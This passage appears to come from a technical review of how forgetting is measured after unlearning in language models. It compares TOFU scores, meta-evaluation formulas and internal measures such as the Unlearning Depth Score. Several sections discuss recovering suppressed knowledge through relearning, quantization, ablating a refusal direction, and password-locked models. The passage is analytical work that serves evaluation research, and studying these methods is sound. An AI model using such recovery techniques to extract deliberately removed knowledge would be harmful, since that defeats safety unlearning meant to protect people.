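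The wording of the test answers also affects how much forgetting an evaluator reports. On Llama-2-7B with the 10 per cent forget set, NPO lowered ES from 0.83 to 0.16 (80 per cent) on the original answers and from 0.31 to 0.12 (60 per cent) on the paraphrases. These percentages are rough, because a model that had never trained on the authors would probably score a little above zero on both. Still, NPO seems to have removed the memorised sentences more thoroughly than the facts in them, and ES on the original answers mainly measures memory of the sentences.

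## Do scores behave as they would for a model that never saw the data?

Because relearning on the forget set teaches a model some of the answers, Dorna and colleagues use the retain model as a control. They fine-tune it on the forget set in the same way as each unlearned model and compare how far the scores rise. An unlearned model that has lost the material should have to learn it from scratch, as the retain model does, so the two scores should rise by about the same amount. If the unlearned model's score rises much more, its score before relearning was probably too low to reflect the knowledge still in the model.

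This sets a fixed standard, whereas Wang and colleagues' correlation compares unlearned models only with one another. Dorna and colleagues combine this standard with a test on models whose training history they know, and call the procedure a meta-evaluation. The experiments use Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 authors. All 12 scores run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more knowledge.

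### Faithfulness

Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts about the 20 authors and 30 models without them. Each group used three training sets.

| Trained on the target facts | Not trained on the target facts |
|---|---|
| All of TOFU | The retain set |
| The retain set, plus the forget-set answers in other words | The retain set, plus the forget-set questions with false answers |
| The retain set, plus biographies of the 20 authors | The retain set, plus biographies of celebrities |

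They trained on each set at five learning rates and saved the model after five and after ten passes, giving 30 models per group. The models trained on false answers are a demanding test because their training data included the authors' names, the questions and sentences of the right form, and lacked only the facts. They will therefore score too high on any measure that rewards TOFU's sentence templates.

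Faithfulness is the AUC between the two groups. If $m(P)$ is the score of a randomly chosen model trained on the facts and $m(N)$ that of a randomly chosen model trained without them, then

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\Pr\big(m(P)>m(N)\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(m(P)=m(N)\big).$$

ES has a faithfulness of 0.92, which means that the model trained on the facts had the higher ES in about 828 of the 900 possible pairs. With 30 models in each group, the standard error is roughly 0.04 even if the models are independent, so the Truth Ratio's higher faithfulness of 0.95 could be due to chance.

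The two groups differ in their training data, which does not fully determine how much the models learned. A small model trained only on biographies, for five passes at the lowest learning rate, may have learned few facts that it can use to answer a question. A perfect measure of knowledge would correctly give such a model a low score, but its faithfulness rating would drop slightly as a result.

### Relearning and quantization

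The robustness test uses roughly 400 models that Dorna and colleagues produced with eight unlearning methods, including GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and two kinds of refusal training. They discard any model that has lost more than 20 per cent of its general usefulness, because nobody would deploy it. For each score, they also discard models that do not count as unlearned, using as the cutoff the value that best separates the two groups in the faithfulness test. The remaining models work well and appear to have forgotten the data, so these are the models for which a developer would have to decide whether to trust the score.

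For relearning, they fine-tune each remaining model on the whole forget set for one pass. Let $m$ be a score before an attack, $m'$ the score after it, and $\Delta=m'-m$ the gain. Relearning robustness is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right),$$

where the subscripts stand for the retain model and the unlearned model. A score gets full marks if the unlearned model gains no more than the retain model, and half marks if it gains twice as much.

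Quantization adds no knowledge, so here the score simply should not rise. Dorna and colleagues round the weights to 4 bits and use only models unlearned at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, because rounding undoes small updates most easily. Their printed formula is $\min(m'/m,\,1)$, which appears to be upside down. If a score doubles after rounding, the printed formula gives it full marks, and if it halves, the formula gives 0.5. The stated aim calls for

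$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right),$$

and this is how a later paper by Lee, Kim and Jo restates it. Dorna and colleagues' discussion also fits the restated version, since they attribute the low marks of the membership tests to rounding that reverses the apparent unlearning.

They combine the two robustness figures with a harmonic mean, $2xy/(x+y)$, which is closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average is. They then combine the result with faithfulness in the same way. For ES, robustness figures of 0.95 and 0.68 give a combined robustness of 0.79, and combining that with a faithfulness of 0.92 gives 0.85.

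| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| EM | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE with paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership: loss divided by compressed text length (ZLib) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
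| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership: Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership: loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership: Min-K%++ (a standardised Min-K%) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

ES ranks first mainly because it does not do badly on any test. The Truth Ratio is the most faithful score, but during relearning, unlearned models recovered it much faster than the retain model gained it. The probability of a paraphrased answer is the least faithful of the twelve scores, but its relearning results are close to the ideal. Three of the four membership tests separate the 60 reference models very well but do badly under rounding.

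The quantization column depends partly on where a score's zero lies. If ES rises from 0.05 to 0.10, $Q$ is 0.5, but if the Truth Ratio rises by the same amount from 0.50, $Q$ is 0.91. If ES were replaced with $(1+\text{ES})/2$, which carries the same information, the rise would be from 0.525 to 0.55 and $Q$ would be 0.95. Faithfulness would not change, nor would relearning robustness for a given set of models. This may be one reason the two probability scores do poorly under quantization, since unlearning can push an answer's probability almost to zero, where even a tiny change is large relative to the starting value.

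Relearning robustness has a related problem, because it compares gains and ignores the starting point. If relearning takes the retain model's ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.50 and that of a model trained to refuse from 0.05 to 0.50, $R$ is only 0.22, although both models end at the same level. Much of the refusing model's gain could be the return of TOFU's sentence templates. A retain model that had also learned to refuse would be a fairer control. ES is less affected, because a retain model's ES should already be close to zero.

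### Different models for different scores

Because of the filter on apparent forgetting, the twelve scores are not all tested on the same models. For example, a model that has only learned to open with a refusal has a low ROUGE and a high ES. Its high ES means that it does not count as unlearned on that score, so it is left out of the test of ES. It is still included in the test of ROUGE, where ROUGE is marked down when relearning brings the answers back.

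That is reasonable in this case, since ROUGE gave the wrong result for this model and ES gave the right one. But a score can also look robust because it passes very few models. If its threshold is so low that only the most heavily altered models fall below it, those models may be slow to relearn. The usefulness filter removes some of them, but not those whose damage is confined to the forgotten subject. Dorna and colleagues found that robustness to quantization was even lower without the filter. Reporting results on one common set of models alongside the filtered results would show how much of each figure comes from the selection of models.

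### Knowledge that a model hides

A larger gap in the faithfulness test is that it covers only knowledge a model is free to express. As the case of Jailbreak ROUGE showed, none of the 30 models with the target facts has been trained to refuse. A developer who has just run an unlearning method needs to know whether a score detects knowledge that training has suppressed. The biography models come closest to testing this, because they learned the facts in a different form from the questions, but that difference is a much milder obstacle than a trained refusal.

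The robustness test is supposed to cover suppressed knowledge, but it does so only indirectly, because nobody knows which of the 400 unlearned models still hold the facts. Dorna and colleagues infer this from how quickly a score recovers, and they use the same evidence to grade the score. The true answer is known only for the 60 models that have no suppressed knowledge.

A direct test would need models that are known to contain the facts but have been trained to withhold them. For example, an evaluator could train models to answer only when the prompt contains a password. Correct answers with the password would show that the knowledge is present, and the evaluator could then check which scores detect it without the password.

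The test also does not cover partial knowledge. Every model in it was trained on the facts about all 20 authors or on none of them, so a score that separates the two groups perfectly could still distinguish poorly between an unlearned model that retains a tenth of the material and one that retains half.

### Penalising change in both directions

Dorna and colleagues' formulas are one-sided: a score loses marks if it rises too much and never for falling. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that a fall can be just as misleading. Rounding the weights can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows, and the one-sided formula gives ROUGE full marks for this. They propose symmetric versions:

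$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|},\qquad R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}-\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}.$$

Suppose that relearning raises the retain model's score by 0.20, one unlearned model's by 0.40 and another's by 0.05.

| Gain of the unlearned model | One-sided $R$ | Symmetric $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.20/0.60 = 0.67 |
| 0.05 | capped at 1.00 | 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40 |

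The two formulas rank these models in opposite orders. For someone worried about overlooked knowledge, the model that gains 0.40 is the alarming one, but the symmetric formula penalizes it less. A gain of only 0.05 could mean that the score misses what the model has relearned, in which case the score should be penalized. It could also mean that the unlearning method made the model hard to retrain, as some methods are designed to do. In that case the score is accurate, but the symmetric formula still penalizes it. Neither formula distinguishes between these cases.

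Both formulas also depend only on the ratio of the gains, not on their size. If the retain model gains 0.01 and the unlearned model gains 0.03, $R$ is 0.33 by the one-sided formula and 0.50 by the symmetric one, although neither model has changed much. If one model gains and the other loses, even slightly, the symmetric $R$ is 0.

Lee, Kim and Jo applied their formulas to 150 models unlearned with the same eight methods, again on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's largest forget set. They mainly wanted to test the Unlearning Depth Score, a new measurement of a model's internal activations, but they also retested all twelve earlier scores.

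| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| EM | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Membership: Min-K% | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Membership: loss | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| Membership: ZLib | 0.867 | 0.938 | 0.487 | 0.737 |
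| Membership: Min-K%++ | 0.816 | 0.883 | 0.431 | 0.677 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.757 | 0.971 | 0.183 | 0.438 |
| ROUGE with paraphrases | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.064 | 0.209 |

ES still ranks first, by a wider margin than before. The Truth Ratio has dropped from third to ninth, the membership tests have moved up from the lower half, and the three ROUGE scores are now last.

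The new formulas alone cannot account for all of this. If a score rises under quantization and its one-sided mark is $q$, its symmetric mark is $2q/(1+q)$, which is higher than $q$. If the score falls, the one-sided mark is 1 and the symmetric mark is lower. Either way, the symmetric mark is at most $2q/(1+q)$, and the same limit holds for averages over many models. Dorna and colleagues gave Min-K% a quantization mark of 0.48, so the symmetric formula could have given it no more than 0.65 on the same models. Lee, Kim and Jo report 0.923. Nine of the twelve scores, including Min-K%, exceed their limits.

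The symmetric formula also does not explain why ROUGE's relearning mark fell from 0.48 to 0.203. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's low marks to unlearned models that recovered far more than the retain model gained. The symmetric formula is more lenient for such models, so ROUGE's mark should have risen.

Much of the difference must therefore come from the models. Dorna and colleagues tested quantization only on models unlearned at the lowest learning rate. Lee, Kim and Jo mention no such restriction, and two thirds of their 150 models used higher rates. Zhang and colleagues showed that larger updates survive 4-bit rounding better, so using higher rates would raise every score's quantization mark. Even faithfulness changed, from 0.90 to 0.817 for EM, although the faithfulness formula stayed the same and the two groups of 30 models are described the same way. A lead of a few hundredths in either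 table is not a good reason for a developer to choose one score over another.

Lee, Kim and Jo also tested a version of each membership test that measures distance from the retain model, much as MUSE's PrivLeak does. Faithfulness hardly changed. The quantization mark for Min-K% fell from 0.923 to 0.710, and the other three tests' marks fell by similar amounts. Part of the fall is probably because an unlearned model that resembles the retain model now has a value near zero, so the same small change is proportionally larger. Relearning marks rose, from 0.532 to 0.697 for Min-K%.

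### A score that never changes

Dorna and colleagues rely on faithfulness to rule out a score that never changes, and they chose the harmonic mean so that a high overall mark would need both faithfulness and robustness. The safeguard is weaker than it looks. A constant score cannot separate the two groups of reference models, but its AUC is then 0.5, not 0. Its quantization mark is 1. Its relearning mark is 0/0 in the one-sided formula, and it is 1 in the symmetric one once the evaluator adds the small number that Lee, Kim and Jo put in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Counting it as 1 in both cases, the constant score's overall mark is

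$$\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.67.$$

That matches Min-K% in the 2025 results and beats two other membership tests. In the 2026 results it beats the Truth Ratio, which separated models with the facts from models without them better than any other score computed from a model's output.

If faithfulness were rescaled to $2\times\text{AUC}-1$, a score that never varies would get zero. With this rescaling, ES, EM and the Truth Ratio still take the first three places in the 2025 figures, with overall marks of about 0.81, 0.76 and 0.71. The probability of a paraphrased answer falls from a tie for third to last place, at 0.54, practically level with Min-K%++. The rescaling therefore changes the case for some of the scores below ES, but not for ES itself.

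Dorna and colleagues then rank eight unlearning methods using the four scores with the highest marks. They subtract each score from 1 and take the harmonic mean, so that higher values mean more forgetting. The retain model gets 0.31 and GradDiff gets 0.97, which is far more forgetting than a model would show if it had never seen the data. When the ranking combines only forgetting and usefulness, GradDiff comes first, with 0.87. When it also includes how closely a model matches the retain model on the four membership tests, GradDiff comes last, with 0.009, and SimNPO comes first, with 0.53. SimNPO's forgetting value is 0.32, almost the same as the retain model's. The membership tests determine this ranking, despite their weak results in the meta-evaluation, because they are the only part of it that lowers a model's ranking for forgetting too much.

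### Models that read images

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) extended the meta-evaluation to models that take both images and text. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on profiles of pictured people, and a benchmark of questions about those people. As before, one group of reference models was trained on paraphrases and biographies, and the other on false answers and unrelated biographies.

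Of the 13 scores tested, BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the correct answer, came first overall with 0.950, and ROUGE-L came second with 0.921. Neither ES nor EM was among the 13, so the results cannot confirm or challenge ES's lead on text models. Seven scores appear in all three studies. The table gives faithfulness first and relearning robustness second.

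| Score | Text, 2025 | Text, 2026 | Images and text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.947 / 0.234 | 0.814 / 0.992 |
| Probability | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.816 / 0.642 | 0.924 / 0.789 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.722 / 0.203 | 0.870 / 0.964 |
| Membership: loss | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.902 / 0.519 | 0.813 / 0.703 |
| Membership: ZLib | 0.92 / 0.59 | 0.867 / 0.487 | 0.826 / 0.623 |
| Membership: Min-K% | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.907 / 0.532 | 0.816 / 0.555 |
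| Membership: Min-K%++ | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.816 / 0.431 | 0.586 / 0.297 |

ROUGE and the Truth Ratio go from among the worst scores under relearning to nearly perfect ones. The relearning formula is the one-sided version from 2025, so it does not explain the change. A likelier explanation is that the original model had little to forget, at least as measured by ROUGE. In Chen, He and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the model trained on all the profiles had a ROUGE-L of 0.242 on the forget set, and the retain model had 0.207. Their accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions was 13.5 and 12.5 per cent. If the models in the test of scores started from a similar point, an unlearned model had hardly any lost performance to regain, so a high relearning mark for ROUGE or BLEU is weak evidence that the score would detect returning knowledge. Answer probability differed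 more between the two models, at 0.499 and 0.254, and its relearning mark was lower.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the gap between a model's Truth Ratios and a retain model's, was the most faithful of the 13 scores, with an AUC of 0.991. Its relearning mark was 0.727. The test's design partly explains the high AUC, because a third of the training sets that leave out the facts consist of the retain set alone, and models trained on those sets should be close to the retain model.

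The quantization marks, most of which are above 0.9, are not comparable with those for text models. Chen, He and colleagues turn each score round so that higher values mean more forgetting before they take the ratio. If a score for remaining knowledge rises from 0.1 to 0.2 after rounding, the forgetting score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the mark is 0.89. The same event gets 0.50 from the one-sided formula for text models and 0.67 from the symmetric one.

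### Probing without the forget set

Dorna and colleagues also tried probing. They read the activations at layer 11 of 16 with an output decoder trained only on the retain set, then compared the resulting scores of unlearned and retain models. Eleven of the twelve scores had a robustness of 0.99 or 1, and Min-K%++ had 0.83. Wang and colleagues had found much larger differences between scores, but they had trained their decoders on the forget set as well.

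The near-perfect marks are not evidence that the scores are good. Dorna and colleagues left probing out of the overall marks because the probed models performed very poorly on every score, which left almost nothing to compare. Chen, He and colleagues left it out for a similar reason. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, probing two layers gave 0.993 and 0.996 for the model trained on all the profiles without any unlearning, and 0.984 and 0.993 for the retain model. Probing found almost nothing even in the model trained on the facts, so it cannot show whether an unlearned model has lost them.

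## Do measurements inside the model hold up better?

Every score so far except probing depends on the output of the model's last layer. A model could still hold a fact in its earlier activations without using it in an answer, and these scores would count the fact as forgotten. Probing measures those activations directly, but its results depended heavily on the decoder's training data.

### How an output can hide a fact

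The last step in a language model is the output head, a matrix $W$ that turns the final activation $R$ into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this step can hide information. Suppose moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same. If the activation encodes a fact by its position along $v$, that fact doesn't affect the output even though it is still in the activation.

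The same holds approximately when the scores change by almost the same amount. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change in any token's score for a unit step along $v$, after subtracting the change common to all tokens. If $S$ is the fact, $C$ the prompt, $Z$ the next token and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for a given fact, then

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the next token reduces uncertainty about the fact. The information in the activation itself does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof shows that hiding is possible, but it does not show that unlearning causes it. A real output head is unlikely to have an exactly invisible direction, because moving along it would have to change every token's score by the same amount, but it may have nearly invisible ones.

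To look for hidden knowledge in real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output head for each layer on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the trained heads generally recovered more knowledge than the models' own answers did. For example, when asked a question about the MUSE news articles, in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a head trained on its layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

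Holding back a fifth of the questions does not fully prevent decoders from learning the answers. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, so a random split would put about sixteen of them in the training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the new heads with the unlearned model's own output and with the original model. Training the same heads on a retain model would show how many of the held-out answers a decoder can produce when the model has no leftover knowledge.

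An unlearned model may also still have the knowledge but refuse to answer. A chat model's activations may contain a direction that controls whether it refuses, and an evaluator can remove that direction while the model runs. In a small test on models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material, this cleanly stopped the refusals in only one model. That model's accuracy on the biology questions did not recover, so refusal was apparently not the reason for its low accuracy.

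### Four internal measures

Lee, Kim and Jo tested four internal measures that need no trained decoder. Each compares the unlearned model with the original model, which was trained on all the data, and with the retain model. Scores run from 0 (like the original) to 1 (like the retain model), so higher scores mean *less* remaining knowledge.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how two models organise the same texts. For each model, the evaluator makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. CKA measures how closely the two tables agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. If $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's CKA with the retain model at some layer, and $C_{\text{unl}}$ is the unlearned model's, the layer's score is

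$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{unl}}-C_{\text{orig}}}{1-C_{\text{orig}}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

These tables affect how a model responds to later training. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that two models with identical outputs but different tables can start to give different outputs after a single training step on their output heads. But the tables reflect grammar, subject matter and much else besides the facts being unlearned, so they can change a great deal while a fact remains in the model.

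**Fisher information** measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights. In its usual simplified form, the value for weight $\theta_i$ is the average squared gradient,

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

In each layer, Lee, Kim and Jo select the 0.1 per cent of weights for which the retain model's Fisher values on the forget set exceed the original model's by the most. They then check how far the Fisher values of those weights have risen in the unlearned model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had already used both CKA and Fisher information to diagnose unlearned models. They argue that small changes near the output can lower accuracy while the features in earlier layers stay intact.

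**Logit Lens** applies the original model's output head directly to a middle layer's activations, skipping the layers above it, and records the probability of the correct answer. The tuned lens, which Wang and colleagues used for probing, is similar but needs a trained decoder for each layer. Logit Lens assumes that middle layers represent information the same way as the last one. If unlearning rotates the activations, the fixed head may miss a fact that is still there.

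In **activation patching**, the evaluator runs two models on the same text, replaces one layer's activations in the target model with those from the source model, and then runs the target's remaining layers. If the correct answer becomes less probable, the target was relying on something the copied activations lack.

### The Unlearning Depth Score, step by step

Lee, Kim and Jo base their Unlearning Depth Score on activation patching. They always copy activations into the original model, because it can produce the answers and use whatever knowledge the activations contain.

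To prepare the test, GPT-5.2 split each of TOFU's 400 forget-set answers into an opening, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", and the fact itself, "Seoul, South Korea". The evaluator feeds in the question and the whole answer but scores only the tokens of the fact, because a model that lacks the fact can still predict many words of the opening. A model predicts each token from the activation at the position before it, so the evaluator patches the activations at the positions just before each token of the fact.

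In the first stage, the source is the retain model. For a fact of $T$ tokens, the drop at layer $l$ is the average fall in log-probability,

$$\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t^{\text{orig}}-s_{t,l}^{\text{patched}}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ of the fact. A large drop means that the original model has information at that layer that the retain model lacks. The evaluator keeps only layers where the drop exceeds 0.05, equivalent to a fall of about 5 per cent in the probability of each token. On average, about 11 of the model's 16 layers pass this threshold. Six of the 400 answers have no such layer and do not count towards the score.

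In the second stage, the evaluator repeats the patching with the unlearned model as the source, which gives the drops $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. The ratio for each layer is

$$e_l=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

The score for one answer is the average of these ratios, weighted by the retain model's drops:

$$\text{Depth Score}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\,e_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}.$$

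The model's score is the average over all answers. The first stage only has to run once. After that, scoring took about 19 seconds for an unlearned 1B model and three minutes for an 8B one on one graphics card.

Ilse Varga is an invented poet born in Szeged. In this example, the town's name is a single token, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.80. The table shows four layers of an imaginary model.

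| Layer | Probability with retain model's activations | Drop | Probability with unlearned model's activations | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | not needed | not needed | ignored |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 1 |

The Depth Score is

$$\frac{0.29\times0+1.39\times0.5+2.77\times1}{0.29+1.39+2.77}\approx0.78.$$

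Lee, Kim and Jo suggest treating the facts as erased from a model if it scores above 0.77, the value that best separated models trained without the facts from models trained with them. The imaginary model would pass because the last layer carries 62 per cent of the weight in its score, even though the original model works as well with the imaginary model's layer-8 activations as with its own. Only the output head runs after a patch at the last layer, so the most heavily weighted part of this score is close to an ordinary probability score.

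### Results for the four measures

Lee, Kim and Jo put the internal measures through the same meta-evaluation as the output-based scores, with the same symmetric robustness formulas.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Combined robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Logit Lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.721 |
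| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The Depth Score ordered about 874 of the 900 pairs of reference models correctly. It and Logit Lens both did better than ES, the best output-based score overall, which had a faithfulness of 0.891 and a combined robustness of 0.859. CKA and Fisher information were less faithful than almost all the output-based scores, so measuring inside the model is not enough by itself. The Depth Score and Logit Lens both measure the probability of a particular fact, which CKA and Fisher information do not.

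CKA may do badly partly because its denominator is small. The original and retain models differ in only a tenth of their fine-tuning data, so their activations are probably very similar. If their CKA were 0.98, a change of 0.005 in the unlearned model's CKA would move its score by a quarter of the scale. CKA's relearning mark is close to 0, which happens when the scores of the unlearned and retain models move in opposite directions or by very different amounts. Fisher information does worst under quantization, and Lee, Kim and Jo attribute this to rounding that distorts the gradients.

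The Depth Score's faithfulness has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so its lead over the Truth Ratio, which scores 0.947, could be due to chance. Its lead under relearning is much larger, at 0.900 against 0.234.

Lee, Kim and Jo also scored models with partial knowledge, which were trained without 10 or 50 per cent of the forget set. The meta-evaluation does not include such models.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1B | 3B | 8B |
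|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% (retain model) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first and last rows would be close to 0 and 1 even if the score were a poor measure, because there the evaluator compares the original and retain models with themselves. The middle rows are evidence that the score tracks the share of missing facts, and the only such evidence from models larger than 1B. None of these models had gone through unlearning, so their missing facts were absent rather than suppressed.

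### Resemblance to the reference models

The faithfulness test may favour the Depth Score, which places each model between an original model and a retain model. If the reference groups follow Dorna and colleagues' design, ten of the 30 models in each group trained on exactly the same data as one of those two. The score should easily distinguish near-copies of the original from near-copies of the retain model.

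The small number of errors limits how much this could have helped. The Depth Score misordered about 26 of the 900 pairs, and 400 pairs contain no near-copy of either kind. Even if all 26 errors fell among those 400 harder pairs, faithfulness on them would still be about 0.935. CKA and Fisher information also use the retain model as their reference but did poorly, so resemblance alone cannot explain the result.

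The larger gap, which also affects the output-based scores, is that none of the 60 reference models has suppressed knowledge. The evidence that the Depth Score detects suppressed knowledge comes instead from the robustness test and individual examples.

### A fact that Logit Lens missed

Lee, Kim and Jo give one such example from a model trained to prefer a refusal to the true answer. The fact to be unlearned is that an author writes "historical fiction". Logit Lens gives an erasure score of 0.801, and the Depth Score gives 0.209. The table shows every second layer from 7 to 15, the last layer.

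| Layer | Logit Lens ratio | Drop with retain model's activations | Drop with unlearned model's activations | Depth Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

Logit Lens scores the fact as completely erased at layers 7 to 13, yet the original model's later layers can still produce it from the same activations. The activations must therefore still contain the information in a form that the fixed output head cannot decode. The two measures agree at layer 15, the last layer, because patching there is the same operation as applying the original output head.

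This is good evidence against Logit Lens, but not against output-based scores in general. A drop of 0.436 at the last layer means that the tokens of "historical fiction" kept about 65 per cent of their original probability on average, compared with 18 per cent for the retain model. Unless unlearning had greatly changed the output head, the genre could therefore still be detected in the model's own output if the evaluator supplied the opening of the sentence. ROUGE might have failed to detect it because the model would open with a refusal, but a probability score restricted to the fact should have detected it.

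A model trained directly on "I don't know" replies had an average Depth Score of 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers. But the difference could also come from where the fact appears in the answer, rather than from how deeply the model forgot it. In a yes-or-no answer, the fact comes first, where training taught the model to begin a refusal. For the other types, the evaluator supplies the opening of the answer, which gets the model past the refusal.

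### What the original model contributes

The Depth Score measures whether the *original* model can use the unlearned model's activations. An attacker with only the unlearned model cannot run the original's later layers, and one who has the original does not need to recover anything.

The patch also covers only the few positions that predict the fact. At all other positions, including the author's name in the question, the original model keeps its own activations, which its later layers can use. A low Depth Score may therefore partly reflect what the original model can reconstruct rather than what the unlearned model could produce alone. The first stage partly corrects for this by excluding layers where the original model can make up for what the retain model lacks. But an unlearned model may lack different things from the retain model. For example, it might still recognise an author but have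 lost the later processing needed to recall their birthplace.

A high score can be misleading too. The right answer becomes less probable if the copied activations lack the fact, but also if the original model's later layers cannot process them. RMU deliberately produces such activations, and Łucki and colleagues restored most of what it had removed from WMDP models with ten unrelated examples. If scrambled activations lower the probability at least as much as the retain model's do, the ratio is 1 even if the fact can still be recovered by other means.

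Clipping also hides over-unlearning, as Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge, because a model that goes too far can get the same Depth Score of 1 as one that matches the retain model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on the forget set far above the retrained model's. The resulting models had a KL divergence from the retrained model of about 5 to 7, compared with 2 to 4 for methods that try to return the model to its state before it learned the material. Lee, Kim and Jo recommend checking general usefulness alongside the score, but that would not reveal damage confined to the forgotten subject.

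The retain model is also an imperfect standard. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which, after an arbitrarily small share of the data is deleted, the retrained model learns a feature that the original model never had. An unlearned model could lose the forgotten data completely and still differ from the retain model because it lacks this feature. The proof concerns a very small network, and the effect is probably weaker in TOFU, where the original and retain models start from the same base model and share most of their fine-tuning data.

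That common starting point also makes patching possible, because it leads the models' layers to represent information in similar ways. A retain model pretrained from scratch would probably organise its activations differently, so copying them into the original model would disrupt the later layers regardless of what either model knew. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, such as the knowledge WMDP tests, even a developer who could afford such a retain model might not be able to use it for the Depth Score.

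### Scoring without a retain model

Lee, Kim and Jo propose a fallback that skips the first stage. The evaluator patches the unlearned model's activations into the original model and averages the drops over all layers and answers. Across the 150 unlearned models, this ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.994 with the full Depth Score, and 96.7 per cent of the models moved by no more than ten places.

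This is useful for choosing between methods, but without a retain model, a developer who has to approve a single model has no reference point for interpreting its score. An average drop of 1.2, for example, could be close to what a retain model would show or far short of it. A shift of ten places could also matter when the developer is choosing among a few similar candidates. Only the first stage requires TOFU-like conditions, so the fallback could in principle be run on WMDP, but its agreement with the full score on TOFU does not establish that it would work there.

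### Evidence from other internal tests

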